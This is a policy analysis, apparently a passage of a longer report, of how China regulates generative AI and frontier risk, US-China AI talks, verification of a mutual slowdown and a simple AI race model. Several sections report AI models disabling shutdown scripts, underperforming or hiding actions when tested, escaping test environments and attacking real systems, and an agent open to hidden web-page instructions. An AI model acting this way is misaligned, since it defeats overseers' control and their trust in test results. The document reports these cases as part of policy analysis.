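The main binding text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The technical details are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025. Together they take a company that wants to launch a chatbot through five stages:

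1. The company samples each source of training data before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company can't use that source. It samples again after collection and then filters everything it has kept. It also needs people's consent to train on their personal information.
2. During training, the company treats the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality. It also checks the model regularly for backdoors, hidden triggers that would change its behaviour.
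3. The company tests the model's answers for 31 types of risk. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must contain none of them. The model must refuse questions that are plainly extreme or that try to draw out banned material, and it must answer all others.
4. The company files its safety assessment with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. The local office reviews the file and sends it to the national regulator.
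5. Once the chatbot is public, the company labels what it produces. Since September 2025, a separate set of binding rules has required a label that people can see and another in the file's metadata.

According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, an AI company puts 1,000 questions to its model for the 90 percent test. The company also draws 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse 95 percent of the 300.

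The filing system is stricter than its terms suggest. The standard is officially only a recommendation, but the regulator uses it to judge filings, so a company that ignores it is unlikely to have its filing accepted. Filing also amounts to seeking approval, because a company can't launch a service until the regulator accepts it. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had accepted 346 services.

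The standard may also be looser in practice than on paper. In the introduction to its translation, CSET questions how enforceable the tougher requirements are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business and MiniMax all helped draft the standard, so they presumably find it acceptable.

The 31 risks come from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a 2024 forerunner of the standard. TC260 is the technical committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Many of the risks would be familiar to a European or American regulator, including discrimination, leaks of personal information and breach of copyright. Others concern what a chatbot may write about China's history and political system.

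A 90 percent pass rate also suits some dangers much better than others. A company whose model is rude about an ethnic group in one answer in twenty can reduce the problem over time. But a model that gave usable instructions for making a pathogen in one answer in a thousand would pass easily and still be extremely dangerous, since anyone who wanted the instructions could keep asking. Developers who test for dangerous capabilities therefore look for the worst thing a determined expert can get out of a model, often with its safeguards switched off.

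### What the rules exempt

The 2023 measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it in-house to write code or do research without filing anything.

This exemption matters little for content control, because a model that nobody outside the company can use won't spread banned opinions. But it matters a great deal for severe risk, which can come from internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. A Chinese company running the same evaluation would not have needed the regulator's clearance, though it could have been prosecuted for hacking afterwards. AI systems that help build their successors, Amodei's biggest worry, would also do that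 work inside the company.

### AI companions and the missing general law

The newest binding rules cover AI services that imitate people, such as virtual friends and partners. They came into force on 15 July 2026 and forbid companies from offering AI partners to minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A draft from December 2025 would also have made companies remind users to take a break after two hours and hand the conversation to a human if a user talked about suicide. The *South China Morning Post* reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents before the rules took effect. The rules are strict enough to make large companies withdraw products, but their purpose is to protect users.

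China still has no general AI law. The State Council listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 it stopped promising a draft. AI Safety in China predicted in March 2026 that legislators would keep adding AI clauses to existing laws instead. One such clause, in the revised Cybersecurity Law, promises state support for AI research and closer monitoring of risks but gives companies no new duties.

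The prospects for a general law have improved since then. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, said China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). He also promised safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. He gave no date, and no official draft was public a month later.

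Courts have meanwhile had to rely on older laws. In September the Supreme People's Court issued guidance to judges on AI disputes, which Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) summarises. Unless another law provides otherwise, a developer is liable only if it was at fault, and judges should consider how large the risk was and what precautions were feasible. A company that has documented its safeguards will find it easier to defend itself. This gives developers some reason to be careful, but a lawsuit would be of little use after a catastrophe.

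### Loss of control in official documents

Chinese leaders have begun to talk about severe risk, mostly in general terms. The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for "full AI lifecycle risk management", with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, whereas the 14th mentioned AI safety only once, in passing. But the only specific dangers the new plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

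Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" (失控) in his July 2026 speech in Shanghai. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech calls this his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically, though in January he had applied it to future technologies in general. The same contributor doubts that it shows a concern with alignment as AI safety researchers understand it. Xi may have meant models that pursue the wrong goals, or a technology that the state fails to supervise. In September a foreign ministry spokesman, asked about warnings from American researchers, called for safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

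China's most specific official writing on severe AI risk is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 publishes under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. In the first version, published in September 2024, TC260 accepted that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. In version 2.0, a year later, it added that a sudden leap in the AI's intelligence might come first, and adopted "trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a governance principle. Carnegie Endowment (2025) stresses that version 2.0 is not binding, but thinks it could show which technical standards and regulations are coming.

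By version 3.0 (2026), TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* was describing incidents that had already happened. In some, models disabled the script meant to shut them down. In others, models deliberately did worse or hid what they had done when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. The preface says that AI has started to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether this outruns human foresight and control. Much of this matches the concerns of safety researchers at Anthropic.

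The framework, though, calls innovation the "first priority" of AI governance and proposes to "actively study" common rules on catastrophic risk. It also treats the United States as a source of danger, listing foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI because sanctions could cut off China's supply of chips and software. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean analysis, the framework also covers threats to the state's ideological security, so it includes all three meanings of 安全.

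Officials have moved fastest on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps. In May 2026 three agencies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Under the policy, developers should get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should have the final say over what an agent does. China has also started to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, believes would be the world's first.

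AI Safety in China reported that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape control but rated the problem a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely to happen soon. In May 2026, an expert interviewed for ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said severe risk had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the government hadn't "made up their mind on what they think of it".

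### Voluntary frameworks and promises

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. The framework is voluntary for Chinese companies and resembles the safety policies of American developers. A company identifies the worst things its model might do, such as helping with a biological attack or escaping human control. For each, it sets a "red line" that the model must never cross and a "yellow line" as an early warning. A model below the yellow line can be released normally. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards. If a model crosses the red line, the company should stop deploying it and, if necessary, stop developing it.

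Chinese companies have also made safety promises. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and others. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, pledged to an industry alliance that they would maintain safety teams and test their models by attacking them. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who saw "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers in these promises.

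The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, links universities, state institutes and laboratories, and represents China in discussions with other countries' AI safety institutes. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that at the association's first big event, in Shanghai that July, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The association can hold meetings and publish research but can't stop a company from releasing a model.

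| Measure | Status | Does it address severe risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding on public services | Not directly |
| National standard on generative AI, 2025 | Recommended, but needed in practice for filing | Barely |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Binding | No |
| Rules on human-like AI, 2026 | Binding | No |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | Guides officials, not companies | In general terms |
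| Policy on agents, 2026 | Government policy, with a mandatory standard in draft | Yes, for agents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and 3.0 | Voluntary | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia framework | Voluntary | Yes |
| Company commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Partly |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | No power to regulate | Yes, through research and meetings |

### What officials enforce

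The regulator enforces its rules. In the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse in spring 2025, the Cyberspace Administration took action against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. Its targets included services that had skipped the filing process, tools for undressing people in photographs, and unlabelled fakes. These are all problems of content or user protection. Severe risk has led to warnings and policy papers, but to no publicly known penalty for a Chinese developer.

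Officials took a gentler approach to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in China in early 2026. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could cause it to leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, according to AI Safety in China. Both bodies advised users on how to run the agent more safely.

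The clearest case of caution slowing the industry came in 2023, when Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules. They launched several major products soon after the rules took effect that August. Beijing was willing to let American companies get further ahead for the sake of political control, but it has never had to show whether it would do the same because of severe risk.

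### What Chinese developers test and publish

Chinese companies publish much less about dangerous capabilities than the leading American ones. Anthropic's count in *2028* supports this, though Anthropic has an interest in the comparison. DeepSeek's September 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model included tests of whether the model gave harmful answers and how easily people could get round its safeguards, but not of how much it could help someone trying to build a weapon. The *South China Morning Post* reported that month that DeepSeek had privately tested its models for dangers such as self-replication and cyberattacks. DeepSeek may be more careful than its publications show, but outsiders cannot check.

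Chinese institutes have published more. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory used its framework to test models from several countries, and none crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line on persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out a yellow-line crossing on biology and chemistry for most models. Newer results from Concordia AI's monitoring project are more worrying. Early in 2026 the project found that safeguards against misuse were improving but protection against loss of control was not. By August several models had crossed a key threshold and the project's measures of risk had risen severalfold, according to AI Safety in China. The project covers models from both countries, so the rise does not show that Chinese models are worse.

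The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu held back the model's weights for a time because of the danger of cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, although Axios contrasted Chinese laboratories with American ones that were slowing releases because of security risks. No rule seems to have forced Zhipu to wait. A delay gives defenders time to repair their software, but once the weights are out, anyone can remove the safeguards and the company can't recall the model.

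The broadest independent comparison of AI companies' safety practices is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants strict limits on AI. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Among the Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba a D-minus, but the American companies Meta and xAI also received a D. The institute had acknowledged in an earlier edition that its grades reward companies for publishing information and regulating themselves, which matters less in a country where the state already regulates AI. On this evidence, the best American companies are clearly more careful than the Chinese ones, and the worst American companies are about as careful as the Chinese ones.

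Incidents don't show that American laboratories are safer either. In August, researchers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of a testing environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, but OpenAI's agents had done far worse in July. A simple count of incidents can't show who is more careful, though, because American laboratories have more capable models, test them harder and disclose more.

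### California's opposite approach

Binding American rules on severe risk come from the states. California's SB 53, the successor to the bill Newsom vetoed, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only in-house. The law protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

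SB 53 and the Chinese rules have almost no requirements in common. California makes a company explain how it handles the risk of a catastrophe, but the company can release its model without passing a test or getting permission. Companies in China do need permission, though no binding rule requires them to explain how they handle catastrophic risk. How much SB 53 achieves will depend on how California implements it, which is the subject of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). A $1 million fine is also trivial for a company that earns tens of billions of dollars.

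A Chinese version of SB 53 would need a much lower computing threshold, or a test of what the model can do, because followers need less computing than leaders. Judging by Epoch's estimate, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with roughly a twentieth of the computing that brings a developer under SB 53.

### Working regulator or censorship system

On one reading, China has already built most of what it would need to regulate severe risk. Companies are used to testing models before release and waiting for approval. Officials know who the developers are and can withhold that approval. Questions about pathogens or cyberattacks could be added to the existing test bank without a new law. Ideas in TC260's frameworks could also plausibly become obligations. Loss of control appeared in the first framework in 2024, the agencies turned it into policy on agents in 2026, and a mandatory standard is now in draft.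 Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the frameworks as the regulator's way to stay influential without rushing into binding rules.

The other reading is that the system exists to protect the Party and addresses severe risk only where doing so serves that purpose. China Media Project argues that the Party's political goals limit what individual companies and scientists can do about safety. It also regards parts of the official idea of safety as "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. Regulators would count a model that conceals what happened in 1989 as safe, even though it misleads its users. After visiting the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that Chinese laboratories largely treat safety as compliance, and that regulators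 focus more on content than on catastrophic risk. If so, a company's safety staff will spend their time on keyword lists, because product approval depends on them.

The second reading better describes the binding rules of late 2026. Three years after the first generative AI rules, Chinese chatbots must meet numerical limits on banned content, but no such limit covers help with biological weapons. The first reading fits the trend, since nearly all official material on loss of control has appeared since 2024 and has grown more specific each year.

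Adding severe risks would still be harder than adding more forbidden topics. An official can judge whether an answer insults the Party by reading it, but to judge whether a model could help with a pathogen, the regulator would need biologists and a secure place to test it. The regulator would also have to examine models long before release, which the exemption for in-house use currently prevents. The text of the agent standard should show how seriously Beijing takes these risks, particularly if it includes a test of whether an agent obeys an order to stop. A general AI law that covered models before their release would be stronger evidence.

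## Whether China would answer restraint with restraint

The sixth premise, that China would not match American restraint, is the hardest to test because the United States has never slowed frontier development nationally. Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks, but that was too short to be much of a test, and the Chinese government may have taken it for an ordinary gap between models.

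If the United States slowed down, China could slow down too, continue at its present pace, or speed up because the American pause made winning look possible. Continuing at the same pace wouldn't prove that China was committed to racing, since Chinese companies would keep developing AI even if the government weren't trying to win a race.

China's response would also depend on what the Americans offered. Beijing might ignore a delay by one company and resent a slowdown that came with tighter chip controls, but accept an agreement that bound both countries equally. Reciprocity requires someone in Beijing to decide to hold back, so it wouldn't count if Chinese models improved more slowly only because there were fewer American ones to learn from.

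China's plans and speeches can't settle whether it would slow down if the United States did. The 15th Five-Year Plan and the AI+ Initiative describe what China intends to do while American companies build as fast as they can, not what it would do if they stopped. Xi Jinping's calls for cooperation are also weak evidence, because he would make them whether he wanted both countries to slow down or only the United States. Chinese leaders may not have decided what they would do. Negotiations are more informative than plans, because officials have to accept or refuse specific proposals.

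### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi authorised talks on the dangers of AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American concern about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

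Sullivan also thinks that Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, is more suspicious. He doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks, since Chinese researchers follow American AI closely and some have said they may never catch up.

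If Sullivan is right, China might become willing to discuss limits once its leaders saw the danger for themselves. Remler's explanation implies that they already understood it and were bargaining. Many American officials believe that China has bargained this way before, winning concessions by presenting itself as the weaker party when it joined the World Trade Organization and in cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration. No Chinese participant has given a public account of Geneva to compare with Remler's.

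Six months after Geneva, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China will evidently accept a limit on AI that applies equally to both countries and requires little sacrifice. This agreement did not slow AI development and included no inspections. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions, and that a nuclear power that is falling behind might be tempted to do the same.

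The dialogue then lapsed. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue it, but they did not seem very interested. They changed their minds in spring 2026, after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company kept it from the public. According to the Los Angeles Times, Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, as Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* notes. Alarm over a new capability led to this agreement, rather than restraint by either country.

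Governments also have reasons to talk that are unrelated to slowing down. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) valued the talks because they would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can learn about the United States in the same way, so their attendance is poor evidence that they would accept limits.

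### What the two governments say they agreed

Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

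| Meeting | What both governments report | What only one government reports |
|---|---|---|
| Peru, November 2024 | Humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nothing significant |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue on AI between the governments | Nothing significant |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents, and more talks by November | United States: the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" |
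| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders discussed AI risks and human control | China: an action plan for the whole relationship. United States: "joint guardrails" and human involvement in major military operations |

The military agreement is the most important of the one-sided claims. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". But neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* by the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America.

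Xi's published words were more general. He said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that China's Foreign Ministry did not mention limits on military systems. Bessent may have been describing a private understanding, or he may have given Xi's general phrase a military meaning that Xi did not intend.

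Even if the understanding is real, it is unclear what it requires. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Armies want AI partly because it is fast. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use it to make decisions more quickly than its adversaries. A rule that let an officer approve hundreds of targets after a glance would take away almost none of that speed.

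Even a strict rule wouldn't show whether China would slow down, because it would limit how armies use AI but leave companies free to develop it at any speed. Bessent made the same distinction when he said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

Trump's own position is less clear. In his speech at the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. On 20 November, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, he gave no details about the guardrails or when the two sides would negotiate them. He could consistently reject worldwide rules and accept a deal between two leaders, but until the deal is written down, Beijing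 has no specific US commitment to match.

As of early December, Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Ahead of the meeting, the Pentagon's top policy official, Elbridge Colby, denied that the United States was "pursuing the strangulation of China" but insisted on a favourable balance of power in Asia, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

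### How Beijing answered the calls to slow down

The closest thing to an American offer of restraint has come from a company. Amodei's essay of 12 September argued for pacing frontier AI development, and two days later a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about it. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said all parties should work together on AI and condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press report, also quotes an editorial in the state-run newspaper *Global Times* that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China.

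The reception was hostile mostly because of the chip controls that Amodei wanted alongside the slowdown. Guo neither accepted nor refused the slowdown itself. Because the essay combined the two, the reaction doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a slowdown alone. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society expressed the Chinese objection by asking, if the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

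Amodei answers that the controls create the lead that makes slowing down safe. That may convince people in Washington, but it gives Chinese leaders no reason to slow down too. An offer to relax some controls in return for a slowdown that Americans could verify would be a much better test of Chinese intentions. It would also be riskier, because China would keep the chips if the deal collapsed.

Chinese leaders also had no official offer to consider. Trump played down the calls for a slowdown the day after the essay appeared, and around the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Any promise he made might not last, because he has two years left in office and Biden's dialogue with China did not survive the last change of president. Even a country that races only in response to its rival would hesitate to hold back in exchange for a policy that the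 next administration could drop.

Some Chinese observers might take restraint for weakness. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July Chinese state media and commentators were claiming that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Anyone who believed this would see an American slowdown as a reason to press on. But such commentary is limited evidence of what China's leaders think, because state media would probably present the talks as a Chinese success whatever the leaders thought.

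A further obstacle is that China is behind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, says any agreement is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA). The terms of a slowdown would also affect whether the United States kept its lead. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and both countries normally progress at the same speed. If both halved their speed, China would need 16 months to reach the present American level. If they agreed on a maximum capability that American models had already reached, China would catch up in eight months and the lead would disappear.

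The United States would therefore prefer a proportional slowdown, while China would prefer a common ceiling. A cap on computing power would also favour China. By Epoch's rough estimate, a cap at the level OpenAI used for GPT-5 would let Moonshot use eleven times the computing power it used for Kimi K2.5. Chinese negotiators could reject one version of restraint and accept another, so an American who saw only the rejection might wrongly conclude that China was committed to racing.

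### What China has proposed

China's own proposals mostly concern governance and warning. Xi wants a global framework for AI that gives developing countries more influence, and has promoted China as a leader in open-source AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

The ministry's think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), has proposed that the two countries agree on terminology for AI risks and on levels of response. The idea is modest but practical, because the Chinese word 安全 covers banned speech as well as loss of control over AI. An American official and a Chinese one could both promise to report "safety incidents" and mean different things. A shared scale would also help the official who receives a report tell a minor problem from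 an emergency.

The think tank's proposal does not commit the government, although the think tank's link to the security ministry makes it more interesting than an academic's proposal. Agreeing on terms and response levels would also leave each country free to develop AI as fast as it liked. China's proposals are therefore good evidence that some of its officials want to manage accidents, but they provide little evidence about whether its leaders would slow AI development.

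### Whether American pressure makes China race

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race premise could be self-fulfilling can be tested. If American race talk and chip controls make China race, Chinese policy should have shifted towards AGI after major American actions, officials should have cited those actions as the reason, and the push for AGI should have weakened when American pressure did.

The two most useful dates are October 2022, when the Biden administration imposed sweeping chip controls, and January 2025. That month, Biden issued a last, broader set of chip rules, Trump took office, and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres.

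| Date | Change in China | Explanation other than American pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | The Politburo calls for the development of general AI | OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| May 2024 | The national chip fund raises a third round, of 344 billion yuan | The fund dates from 2014 |
| March 2025 | Authorities advise AI executives not to visit the United States | DeepSeek's success had made Chinese researchers more attractive to foreign rivals |
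| April 2025 | Xi tells the Politburo to "win an advantage" in AI | DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January |
| August 2025 | The State Council sets out the AI+ Initiative | The premier had announced an "AI+" drive in March 2024 |
| March 2026 | The five-year plan promises "unconventional measures" for chips and mentions general AI | China has long wanted its own chips, and Beijing's city government already had a programme on general AI |

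The timing fits the claim and the other explanations equally well. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the chip controls, and DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration. Any Chinese policy that followed could have been a response to American pressure, to a new technology, or to a domestic success.

The direction of the changes is more informative, because China's strongest commitments are about chips, not AGI. The AI+ Initiative came a month after Trump's "Winning the Race" plan, but it was about using AI in the economy. If it was a reaction to the American plan, it doesn't look like an attempt to race to AGI.

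China has retaliated against American controls through trade. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced new limits on chip sales, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons. It later suspended the ban as part of a trade truce. When the Commerce Department restricted rented computing in November 2026, China threatened countermeasures again, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The timing leaves little doubt that China was responding to the controls in both cases, but this kind of retaliation puts pressure on Washington without bringing AGI any closer.

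According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators widely agree that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. They have an interest in making that argument, since they want the curbs lifted. Trump has made the same argument, saying that if America won't sell chips to Chinese companies, "they'll make them themselves".

Beijing's reluctance to let in H200 chips after Washington approved their export doesn't show whether China would answer restraint with restraint. If the earlier controls caused that reluctance, American pressure did change China's behavior, but American restraint would come too late to reverse the change.

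Race talk may also do harm by weakening Chinese officials and researchers who want more caution. The complaint by a participant at the Shanghai conference about the American plan's opening line is evidence of this. But official Chinese writing about loss of control became much more detailed between 2024 and 2026, when American politicians were constantly talking about a race, so any discouragement hasn't stopped this work.

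There is a reasonable case that American pressure strengthened China's push for its own chips, but very little evidence that it has made the Chinese state race to AGI. The United States has not started a government-run project to build AGI. If it did, Chinese leaders might respond by racing, even if they would ignore a slogan.

### Checking that both sides had slowed down

Even if both governments wanted to slow down, each would worry that the other was cheating. A reliable agreement would need five things:

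1. A definition of what the two countries are limiting. This could be the computing power for a training run, what a model can do in tests, or the use of AI to develop its successor.
2. A way for each government to know what its own companies are doing, including with models that they never release.
3. A way for each to tell the other about its data centres, large training runs and accidents.
4. A way to check that what the other says is true.
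5. An agreed response if one of them finds a violation.

Most of what a mutual slowdown would require does not exist. The two governments have published no definition of a slowdown. China's chatbot rules exempt models that companies use only in-house, and American rules on such models come mainly from states such as California. The new American chip rule will give data centre owners a reason to find out who rents their computers, though only to keep Chinese companies out.

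The incident channel is a first step toward the third item. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then need a threshold for alerting each other and technical staff to run the channel. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

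Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. A communication channel would help most with accidents, because a government whose hospitals had just lost power could learn that the outage was unintended. But a channel depends on the sender's honesty, and a country secretly training a forbidden model would not report it.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. No such exchange appears in public accounts of the meeting. Shared tests would help with the first item, since a limit on dangerous capabilities works only if both countries measure them the same way.

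The fourth item, checking, is the hardest. Satellite images can show where large data centres are but not what the computers inside are doing. Inspectors could find out by examining the chips or the companies' records, but American companies would then have to let in people who might report to Chinese intelligence, and China would have to reveal how many chips it has, including smuggled ones. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements, though both governments would have to trust that AI.

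Military diplomacy gives some idea of how slowly mutual restraint on AI could develop, though ships and aircraft are much easier to observe than AI training runs. American and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. According to The Korea Times, progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree with each other.

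The incident channel could still provide the first real evidence of how China responds. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and Beijing told Washington before the Americans noticed, Chinese officials would be giving a rival embarrassing information they could have kept secret. A verified slowdown would require both governments to do that routinely.

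## How the plans change when the assumptions change

Nobody yet knows how China would respond to an American slowdown, but people who write safety plans still have to choose. They can use simple mathematical models to work out which assumptions change the best choice, and by how much, but not to predict what China will do.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with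 probability 0.3.

Three other numbers describe the race:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *e* is enmity, or how much each team minds losing. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*.
- *μ* is the importance of skill. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, the gaps between teams are usually too wide for a team to close by skipping precautions.

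Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and all choose the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the one case out of *n* where the team would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss balance, which happens when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is above 1, they choose complete safety.

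The table shows the chance of disaster that the model's formulas give when *μ* is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages are not forecasts, but they show a useful pattern. Less enmity always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does too. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind.

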